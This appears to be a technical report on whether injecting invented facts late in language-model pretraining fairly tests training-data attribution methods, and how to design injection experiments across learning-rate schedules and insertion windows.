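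The model quickly reached the guessing level and stayed there before it began to learn about individual people. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was developing its attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. To predict a birthplace, it has to use the person's name. Until it does, the correction from each prediction error goes mostly to the wrong tokens, and the link between name and birthplace forms very slowly.

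Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training from scratch with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from the first 1,000 updates, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, because at that stage the model attends to the type of attribute and neglects the name. They conclude that a model does not retain data it was trained on before the plateau ends.

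A late insertion test skips this phase because the finished model already has the attention patterns. If the conclusion holds for ordinary pretraining, testers would overestimate how well the model keeps facts from early training. They would also score attribution methods incorrectly. The correct influence for a document from the plateau would be zero, but a method that performs well in late tests might still credit the document because its gradient matches the question.

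Documents from the plateau can also improve a model's recall of facts they do not mention. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on biographies of a small subset of people and then on everyone's, it ended up knowing more overall. The repeated early biographies shortened the plateau, which left more time to learn about the other people. Neither a late test nor a question about a document's own fact would detect this influence.

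The experiment simplifies real pretraining. The corpus contained only biographies, and the people in the main experiment all appeared equally often, whereas real text mentions some people far more than others. The researchers found that moderately uneven frequencies shorten the plateau. A large model also learns many kinds of facts, and its plateaus for different kinds may end at different times. Chang and colleagues' early checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model learned fictional passages as readily as the later checkpoints did, so it had apparently passed any such phase. The objection is therefore serious for the first few percent of a long run and much weaker afterwards.

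### Does a mature model learn new facts less well?

Zucchet and colleagues found evidence that, after the plateau, new facts become easier to learn as training continues. They divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained on the groups in turn. Each new group was easier to learn than the one before, until the learning rate became so low that the weights hardly changed. In a run with eight groups, the final model remembered the seventh group better than the eighth, even though it had trained on the eighth more recently. The schedule calculations predict this pattern when the learning rate decays almost to zero.

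Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about large models in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They treat the feed-forward layers, which other researchers have linked to stored facts, as a collection of memory vectors that the model combines in varying amounts. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the model uses these vectors, averaged over many tokens. A layer that used four vectors equally would have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If it used one vector 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, its entropy would be 0.17. In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining, so the models came to rely on a narrower set of vectors.

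To test whether knowledge entropy affects learning, Kim and colleagues continued training checkpoints from different stages on 205,000 biomedical abstracts. They inserted 130 fictional passages, ten times each, from a slightly modified version of Chang and colleagues' dataset. Models from later stages improved less on the fictional facts, and their performance on six standard tests fell more. Across the checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with the amount learned and −0.96 with the amount forgotten.

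Any quantity that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate strongly with these results, so the correlations are weak evidence that entropy is the cause. An intervention by Kim and colleagues gives better evidence. They scaled up the half of the memory vectors that the final model used least, and the modified model generally learned more and forgot less. Scaling the same vectors down gave worse results. However, the improved model still did worse than a mid-stage checkpoint with similar entropy, so entropy can explain only part of the decline.

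The disagreement with Chang and colleagues is striking because both groups used OLMo and nearly the same passages. Several differences in procedure could account for it:

- Chang and colleagues measured the gain within 50 updates of each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues measured it after the whole extra stage, so their figure combines learning with some forgetting.
- Chang and colleagues continued on the original pretraining mixture. The biomedical abstracts were a greater change of subject, although Kim and colleagues saw the same decline with general web text.
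- Kim and colleagues included checkpoints from the very end of pretraining, while Chang and colleagues stopped at 64 percent.
- Kim and colleagues mainly used a learning rate of 0.0004. The OLMo rates in the table fall in a straight line that would reach about zero at the end of the run, so the final model faced a very large jump.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 and still found the decline, but even the lower rate is far above the one at which the final model had just been training. Both studies' findings may therefore be correct. A model's ability to learn a fact could rise while its recall mechanisms form, stay about level through most of pretraining and fall near the end, particularly when a new stage suddenly raises the learning rate. No single experiment has measured this whole pattern, and the studies that suggest parts of it used different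 models, texts and measures.

If the finished model learns invented facts less readily, the end of pretraining is an unrepresentative place to insert them. Each fact would need more repetitions before the model could state it, which would make it less like a fact that appeared once or twice in ordinary text.

### What happens to a fact after the model has learned it

A fact inserted late also has little time to change afterward, even if the model initially learned it as it would have learned an early one. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) followed these changes inside several models. They took everyday concepts and their properties from a public database, replaced the real names with invented ones, and trained the models on the result, then on unrelated biographies. For each concept, they identified a "concept circuit",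 the smallest set of connections inside the model that preserved at least 70 percent of its performance on that concept.

The circuits became denser as the models learned the concepts and then stabilized. When training moved to the biographies, the circuits briefly became denser still, then thinned out and settled at a new level. Yao and colleagues suggest that the new material is at first entangled with the old, and that the circuits later weaken. The more strongly a model had learned a concept, the more of that knowledge it tended to lose.

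A tester who queries the model soon after inserting a fact may therefore be testing before or during this rearrangement. The fact's gradients may then differ from those it would have after long training, so a score that compares gradients could perform differently. The evidence for this is indirect, because Yao and colleagues did not compute attribution scores. They studied fine-tuning-like stages on narrow datasets, and the correlations between circuit structure and learning or forgetting were only about 0.4 to 0.5.

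New facts can also affect answers that have nothing to do with them. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted single texts into the training of several language models. One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. The effect was strong when the model had initially given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand, and weak when the probability was higher.

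Invented facts are usually surprising, so late tests may often produce such side effects. If the inserted text raises the probability of "vermilion" in a question about sand, a score that credits the text is correct even though the text is not about sand, but a tester who counts only the matching question as a success would mark it as an error. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared after the text had been one of eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. A single exposure in a pretraining batch of thousands of sequences is much milder, so the risk applies mainly to intensive fine-tuning.

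### Traces of training order in a model's activations

Facts learned late may also carry a detectable sign that they were learned recently. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, on six datasets in succession. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different group of historical figures, 16,000 in total, with their names replaced by random strings. The researchers then asked the model new questions about these figures and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

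When the researchers averaged the activations for each of the six datasets, the averages lay along a line in training order. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, distinguished figures in the first dataset from figures in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including figures it had not seen. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially the oldest ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a model that had gone through two stages to state which stage a name came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8 percent of the names left out of the fine-tuning.

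The probes still worked at most positions in the text after the researchers balanced the data for the size and distribution of the activations and for several measures of confidence. Greater confidence about recent names alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. The pattern also appeared in other models of up to 8 billion weights and when the model saw each training example only once.

The mark reflects recent exposure more than first exposure. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the older datasets, that dataset's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. But recency does not fully explain the mark. After 30 further passes over all six datasets mixed together, the model had seen all the data equally recently, yet a probe could still separate the first dataset from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. The amount of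 training also mattered, since 15 passes over a dataset moved its average further along the line than five did.

This could influence an attribution score because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the layer's input activations, so texts with similar activations tend to have more similar gradients. If a question about a late fact and all the late documents share a "recent" component, a gradient comparison could slightly favour every late document, whatever its content. A test that compares late injected documents with older text could succeed partly because the score reflects recency. Nobody seems to have tested this. The effect may well be small, because the plane that best separates the six averages contained only 1.13 percent of the variation in the activations.

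It's also unclear whether pretraining produces the same mark. The direction was almost the same in independent fine-tuning runs, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that it existed in the pretrained model. However, each of their fine-tuning stages was a block of related material, while pretraining usually mixes its sources. They leave open whether the direction can reveal the order of pretraining data. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing competing candidates from the same late stage, although this also hides any recency bias.

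### Facts with many exposures

All these comparisons assume that a fact has one insertion step. An ordinary fact usually appears in many documents throughout training, so there is no single step at which the model learned it.

Chang and colleagues propose that a fact has a learnability threshold, the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of it. If mentions are further apart, each gain fades before the next mention. For the early checkpoint, their fitted estimate was that a gain is completely lost after roughly 100 billion tokens. OLMo's pretraining covered about 2.3 trillion tokens, so a fact would need at least 23 evenly spaced mentions for knowledge of it to keep accumulating. A fact with 10,000 evenly spaced mentions would recur every 230 million tokens, well within the threshold. The researchers caution that the true threshold probably differs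 from the fitted one. It would also change as the learning rate falls.

Suppose that the same fact appeared at all six insertion steps in the earlier schedule calculation, from update 200 to update 9,536, and that the predicted final effects added up. The first mention would account for 0.2 percent of the total and the last three for 73 percent. Removing the first document would barely change the finished model, so a faithful score would rank it near the bottom.

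A simple sum leaves out some of the first exposure's effect. Chang and colleagues found that a passage had its largest immediate effect the first time the model saw it, and that later exposures had smaller, fairly constant effects. An early document may also help the model recognize later statements of the same fact. But these possibilities do not make the first mention easier to find with an attribution score, because part of its contribution then comes through other documents.

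Finding the first document in training that stated a fact is therefore a different task from finding the documents the model's answer now depends on. Someone who has the corpus and its training order can find the first mention by searching for the earliest text that states the fact. Attribution scores address the second task, and a correct list of the documents the answer depends on may omit the first mention.

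Even the list of relevant documents is uncertain for an ordinary fact. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified pretraining documents that seemed to contribute to particular answers, because the documents either mentioned the relevant terms together or were matched to the question by a search method. The researchers then edited those documents and retrained the model on them. The documents these existing methods found did not fully explain why the model could answer the questions, so some of its knowledge presumably came from text the methods missed.

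### What a late test can and cannot support

Late insertion is still useful for testing how well a method traces facts learned late in training. Suppose a developer continues training a model on a new batch of news articles, and the model then gives a wrong date for an event that only one or two of them mention. The source is recent, few other documents could be responsible, and the model has learned the fact only weakly. A late test with similar learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of repetitions reproduces these conditions well. If a method ranks the inserted document first among articles from the same stage, there is good reason to expect it to rank the source of the wrong date first too.

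A high success rate on invented facts inserted late in pretraining does not show that a method can trace what a model knows in general. The result does not transfer directly to a rare fact from the first tenth of pretraining. Most of that fact's effect may have disappeared, in which case a low score would be right, but a late test cannot show whether the method would give one. The result transfers even less to a common fact that the model has known since early training, because the answer depends on many documents and the question's gradient at the finished model may be close to zero.

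A method that fails on late facts may still work on ordinary pretraining text, because intensive fine-tuning can cause the failure by saturating the gradients or spreading the new fact into unrelated answers. In retraining experiments on small models, trajectory formulas were more accurate for examples near the end of training, so a good result on late facts may be close to the best such a method can achieve.

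### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would insert the same facts at several stages of pretraining, in separate but otherwise identical runs, and train each run to the end. In each run, testers would measure how much removing each fact changes the finished model and compute the fact's attribution score. If the scores track the removal effects equally well at every stage, late insertions are a fair substitute for early ones under that method and schedule. If the scores at one stage are too high or too low by a similar factor for all the facts, testers could correct for it. If the scores at an early stage do not rank the facts correctly, good results on late insertions are not evidence that the method works for facts learned early.

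No published study seems to have done all of this. Chang and colleagues inserted passages at three stages, but they did not use twin runs or compute attribution scores, and they stopped 2,500 updates after each restart. Banaei and colleagues measured the final effects of thousands of documents across one training stage, but did not compute attribution scores for them. Wang and colleagues computed scores across a language model's training, but checked them against the effects of actually removing data only on a small image classifier.

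Nadkarni and colleagues' procedure provides a template. Testers load a saved checkpoint with its optimizer state, change the batches that followed it, retrain on the changed data and compare the result with the original model. If they use invented facts, they know which documents are relevant. But they would have to compare the models at the end of pretraining, not at the next checkpoint, because overwriting the early facts takes time.

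Because of this requirement, restarting a run at 8, 21 and 64 percent of pretraining takes about as much compute as two full runs, assuming that the original run can serve as the twin. Most researchers could not do this with a 7-billion-weight model, but it is quite feasible with a 124-million-weight model like the one Speck and Shepard trained in under ten hours. An experiment on a small model would at least show whether a score's accuracy depends on when the model learned a fact. It could also include insertions in the first few percent of training, which the existing comparison of OLMo checkpoints leaves out.

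## Running an injection test that separates timing from scoring error

An injection test can separate a recency effect in the model from an error in the attribution score if the tester measures both at several insertion steps and under more than one learning-rate schedule. The steps below are in the order a tester has to decide them, because early choices, such as where to insert the facts, limit what later comparisons can show.

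### Choosing the form of insertion

Testers can insert facts in four main ways, and each of them changes something else along with the timing.

| Form of insertion | Advantage | What changes along with timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over one run | One run covers every insertion step | Late facts meet a lower learning rate, less later training and a more developed model |
| Confined to a window, with one run per window | Each finished model contains facts from one period only | Copies of a fact sit closer together than in a scattered run |
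| Resumed from a saved checkpoint, with optimizer and schedule restored | The tester skips the earlier part of the run | Most testers stop soon after the insertion, so early facts fade less than they would by the end of pretraining |
| Fine-tuned after pretraining | Least compute | The learning rate, batch size and type of text all change at the moment of insertion |

The best compromise for a test of timing is usually to inject facts in several short windows within one run. If a window covers 2 percent of the updates, all its facts are injected at almost the same learning rate and followed by almost the same amount of training. The tester can check whether the score ranks the facts within a window correctly, then compare windows to see the effect of timing.

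A tester who resumes from a checkpoint has to load the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW scales each gradient using a running average that, at the common setting of β₂ = 0.999, reaches back about 1,000 updates. If that average restarts from zero, the first updates move nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. A fact inserted at that point has an unusually large immediate effect, and the same updates disturb what the model had already learned.

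### Replacing text and assigning facts at random

Adding a document to the corpus shifts every later document, so the run and its twin would then read different batches. Replacing existing text avoids this. Wei and colleagues spliced each text into a gap between two documents in a training sequence, then cut the sequence back to its original length without truncating the inserted text. Banaei and colleagues replaced whole 4,096-token chunks and filled any leftover space with the original text. They inserted nothing in the first or last 1 percent of the run and never put two copies of a document in the same batch.

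The tester writes the facts in matched pairs, such as two invented governments described in passages of the same length and structure. A coin flip decides which of the two goes into the first run. The partner goes into the same slot of a second run that is otherwise identical. Each run then serves as the other's twin, much as in Speck and Shepard's comparison of two passages. If the first run trains on fact A and the second on fact B, the effect for the pair is

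The estimate is ½ × [(second run's loss on A − first run's loss on A) + (first run's loss on B − second run's loss on B)].

Suppose the losses on A are 2.50 in the first run and 2.60 in the second, and the losses on B are 2.58 and 2.52. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the effect is their average, 0.08. If the second run's loss is 0.02 higher on all invented text, the difference is 0.02 too high for A and 0.02 too low for B, and averaging cancels the error.

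Passages have to be matched before they are randomly assigned. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, scored candidate book excerpts with a model trained only on the rest of their corpus. They removed duplicates, outliers and excerpts that this model had already memorized, then divided the others into 12 groups of 2,810 with similar average difficulty. Speck and Shepard matched their two fluent passages on how much each one changed the gradient of the whole batch, to within 0.14 percent. Their method suits a timing test better, because two passages can be equally hard to predict and still change the weights by different amounts.

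Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as LaTeX source but matched them with held-out papers whose text was extracted from PDFs. Because of this mismatch, the twin's scores alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, even though it had trained on neither. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted paper scores above a randomly chosen held-out one, so 0.5 means no difference.) When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48. Any tester can run this check on the twin before looking at the attribution scores.

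The facts should also be fluent prose. Banaei and colleagues found that scores for random tokens and for text sampled from a model were unstable across runs, and they left both out of their main results. If the facts are repeated, the tester can use either identical copies or paraphrases, as long as every window uses the same kind. Chang and colleagues found that ten identical copies produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot it faster, so little difference remained after 2,000 updates.

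Finally, the tester randomly assigns pairs to windows, with a new assignment for each seed. Otherwise, an easy fact that is always in the last window would look like a recency effect.

### Breaking the link between lateness and a low learning rate

On an ordinary schedule, the learning rate is low whenever a fact is injected late in training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 100,000 updates and watermarked some of the training data by adding random noise to the token embeddings. Later watermarks were easier to detect with a statistic computed from gradients. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this "recency bias" and take it as a sign that late data influence the finished model disproportionately. That may be right, but a gradient statistic can favour late examples even if those examples have no extra influence, and an experiment on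 one schedule cannot separate the two explanations.

A second learning-rate schedule can separate timing from scoring error. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 updates, facts are inserted around updates 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000. The learning rate falls linearly from 0.0006 to zero in one arm and stays at 0.0003 in the other, so the rates sum to 3.0 in both. The table ignores warm-up.

| Insertion step | Rate at insertion, linear decay | Remaining rate, linear decay | Rate at insertion, constant | Remaining rate, constant |
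|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 2.43 | 0.0003 | 2.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.00042 | 1.47 | 0.0003 | 2.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.00030 | 0.75 | 0.0003 | 1.50 |
| 7,000 | 0.00018 | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |
| 9,000 | 0.00006 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |

Facts inserted at update 5,000 have the same learning rate, surrounding text and number of later updates in both arms. Only the remaining learning rate differs, at 0.75 under decay and 1.50 under the constant rate, so a difference in their final effects mostly reflects later overwriting. Facts inserted at update 3,000 under decay and at update 5,000 under the constant rate have nearly the same remaining learning rate, but the model trains on the first group at 1.4 times the learning rate of the second. Comparing them shows the effect of the learning rate at insertion. Facts inserted at update 7,000 under decay and at update 9,000 under the constant rate form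 a similar pair, except that the constant arm now has the higher learning rate at insertion.

These comparisons are imperfect because the two models followed different schedules before the insertion. A tester can remove that difference by branching, so that both arms start from one saved checkpoint, train on the facts at the same learning rate and only then follow different schedules. Branching takes less compute than training a full second arm, but each branch covers only one insertion step.

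### Scoring every checkpoint

The final model alone is not enough to measure how much was forgotten, so each injection window needs a checkpoint just before it, another about 50 updates after its last insertion, and more at regular intervals until training ends.

The right quantity to track is the loss on the questions about the facts. Speck and Shepard also tracked the gap in ordinary training loss between an injected run and its twin. The gap shrank to about a tenth of its initial size within ten updates, then grew more than a hundredfold by about update 300, 100 updates after the insertion. The pattern was the same for fluent prose and random characters. A tester who relied on this gap would get very different answers depending on when they measured it, and would learn nothing about the passage.

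Storage does not have to limit the number of measurements, because the training script can pause, compute the losses on all the questions and save only those numbers. The attribution method may still need full sets of weights, so the tester has to decide which checkpoints to keep before the run begins.

The position of the answer in the text also matters. Von Arx and Dieudonné found that their models recalled the beginning of a repeated excerpt far better than randomly chosen stretches of it. If questions about late facts ask for the opening sentence and questions about early facts ask for something in the middle, the difference in recall will look like forgetting.

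### Removing facts singly or in groups

The true effect in this test is the trajectory-specific influence on the finished model. If a fact has several copies in its window, the tester removes them all and compares the measured effect with the sum of their attribution scores.

Removing facts one at a time takes a separate run for each fact. Swapping all the pairs at once, as in the two-run design above, takes one run but assumes that the facts do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent when the outcome of each has the same probability distribution whether or not any of the others is present. They put ten experiments into a single training run and proposed a test of independence that takes little compute. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they trained for a few steps with one experiment's data making up about 1 percent of the text, then measured the outcomes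 of all ten experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and once for all of them together.

The test found dependence where other researchers had suspected it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The test found no significant dependence among the ten experiments. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using more compute. They trained three models, each with only one type of inserted text in its training data, and compared them with the model trained on all three types.

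Invented facts that share a template or a subject are more likely to interact than unrelated ones. A tester can run the short test on groups of facts and rewrite any group that changes the answers about another. A few steps of training cannot reveal an interaction that develops slowly, so it helps to add one full run that swaps only a random half of the pairs. If a fact has the same effect in that run as when all the pairs are swapped, the groups are small enough.

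If training an exact twin isn't feasible, a run with the same recipe but a different seed, and so a different data order, is nearly as good for measuring average effects. Banaei and colleagues estimated that detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with 80 percent power, would take 13 matched pairs when comparing against the exact twin, 14 against a different-seed run and 87 against the checkpoint from before the insertions. A different-seed run is less suitable for judging scores of individual facts, because it adds noise to every measured effect.

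### An invented design with misleading results

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. The tester trains a model the size of GPT-2 on the two schedules above. Each of the five windows lasts 200 updates and holds 20 pairs of facts, so every run contains 100 facts. Each fact appears eight times, in different batches. With 256 sequences per batch, the insertions replace one in 3,200 training sequences.

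Each of the two schedules has three random seeds with two runs per seed, which makes 12 runs. One more run per schedule, with only half of the pairs swapped, brings the total to 14. At the speed of Speck and Shepard's runs, the experiment takes about six days on one such machine. Removing each fact separately from each of the 12 runs would add 1,200 runs. Restarting each of these from the checkpoint before the fact's insertion would cut the added compute to that of about 600 full runs.

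Using eight copies lets the test detect smaller differences between windows. Each window has 60 pairs per schedule over the three seeds. If effects vary from fact to fact as much as they did for the arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 run, the test could reliably detect a difference between two windows of about 85 percent of the average effect with single copies, and about 23 percent with eight.

Suppose the results are as follows, in arbitrary units. The measured effects follow the one-direction rule with a forgetting constant of 1. The average score in each window is the same under both schedules. Within a window, both the effects and the scores have a standard deviation of 3.

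| Insertion step | Measured effect, constant rate | Measured effect, linear decay | Average score | Correlation within window, constant rate | Correlation within window, linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 6 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 10 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 7,000 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 9,000 | 22.2 | 5.8 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
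| All facts together | 9.4 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Within each window, the score barely predicts which facts had larger effects, but a tester who ran only the constant-rate arm and pooled all the facts would still report a correlation of 0.78 between scores and true effects. The pooled correlation is high because, at a constant rate, facts inserted later have larger effects and also tend to get higher scores. Using the insertion step alone as the score would give a correlation of 0.88.

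Under linear decay, the late facts no longer have the largest effects and the pooled correlation drops to 0.17. A tester who runs this second schedule can therefore detect the problem even without examining the results within each window.

Noise in the measured effects can also lower correlations within windows. The two half-swap runs help check this, because each gives a second measurement of the effects of the facts it swaps. If the two measurements correlate at 0.64, even a perfect score could only reach a correlation of about 0.8, the square root of 0.64, with either of them. That ceiling may be slightly too high, since both measurements share one of their runs. The observed correlations average 0.05, so noise cannot be the main reason they are low. Each correlation in the table has a standard error of about 0.1, and their average within one arm has a standard error of about 0.04, so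 the data are compatible with a score that carries no information within a window.

The opposite pattern, with high correlations within windows and a wrong trend across them, is easier to repair. The tester can multiply the scores in each window by the ratio of the average effect to the average score in that window. The tester should compute these ratios on some seeds and check the correction on others, and the ratios apply only to the schedule used to measure them. In the invented results, this correction would remove the false trend but leave scores close to random.

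A score may still pass a simpler retrieval test, which only requires the document that states a fact to outrank other documents for the question about it. Names shared by the document and the question can be enough to pass, so the tester should also score the held-out partners as placebo facts.

### Signs that the test has gone wrong

The clearest sign of a timing bias is a score that follows the insertion step when the true effect does not. Under linear decay in the example, the first and last windows have similar measured effects, 4.8 and 5.8, but average scores of 2 and 18. A tester can also fit a regression that predicts the score from the measured effect and the insertion step. Window averages are safer for this, because with individual facts, noise in the effects makes the regression assign part of the true timing trend to the insertion step.

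An effect that appears before the insertion points to a fault in the experiment. The two runs may have read different batches, one fact of a pair may already occur in the corpus, or an earlier insertion may concern the same subject. If the test has several insertion windows, the tester can check for an exact match between the two runs' weights only before the first window. After that, facts not yet inserted should have a measured effect close to zero on average.

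Models never learn some inserted facts. When Kim and colleagues inserted each passage only once into a model from the end of pretraining, the model gave the invented facts a lower probability after the extra training than before it. Chang and colleagues removed outliers because unlearned facts can produce extreme surviving fractions. But removing all unlearned facts would introduce a new bias. If the model learns fewer facts in the last window because the learning rate is low, dropping the unlearned ones leaves only the most memorable late facts and makes late insertion look more effective than it was. The main comparison should therefore include every assigned fact.

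Bordt and Pawelczyk used a control algorithm to make sure their model learned a set of invented facts. Every 1,000 updates, the algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later batches. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of the related questions correctly. The method is useful for finding how many repetitions a fact needs, but in a timing test it would give different windows different numbers of copies. A tester should therefore use it in a pilot run to choose the number of copies, then use the same number in every window.

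If the optimizer was reset, the ordinary training loss usually jumps right after the restart in both runs, and the immediate effect is much larger for facts inserted in the first few hundred updates than for facts inserted slightly later. If the training script also restarted the schedule, the logged learning rate will differ from the planned one. The logs should also record where each insertion actually went, because filtering or displacement affected a few of Banaei and colleagues' documents.

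### What to report

Speck and Shepard fixed their main comparison and its statistical test before they trained any model. A tester should fix the attribution settings in advance too, since they can reverse the order of early and late facts. A reader can judge the result only if the report includes the following:

- The definition of influence, the measure of performance (loss or probability) and the checkpoint to which the influence refers.
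- The optimizer, batch size and full learning-rate schedule, including warm-up, and for each window the insertion steps, the rate at insertion and the remaining rate.
- The text of the inserted and held-out facts, the number and wording of the copies, the search for overlaps with the corpus and the method of assigning facts to windows.
- The runs that served as twins, any difference in hardware or data order between them, and the result of the check before the first insertion.
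- The immediate and final effect in each window, with the uncertainty, the smallest effect the test could have detected and the number of facts that the model never learned.
- The attribution method with its checkpoints, learning-rate weights and normalization, the candidates it ranked, and which of these settings the tester chose after seeing results.
- The agreement between scores and measured effects within windows and across them, separately for each schedule, next to the repeatability of the measured effects and the scores of the held-out facts.
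- The loss on every question at every scored checkpoint and the score of every candidate, as data files, so that others can repeat the comparison with a different definition of influence.
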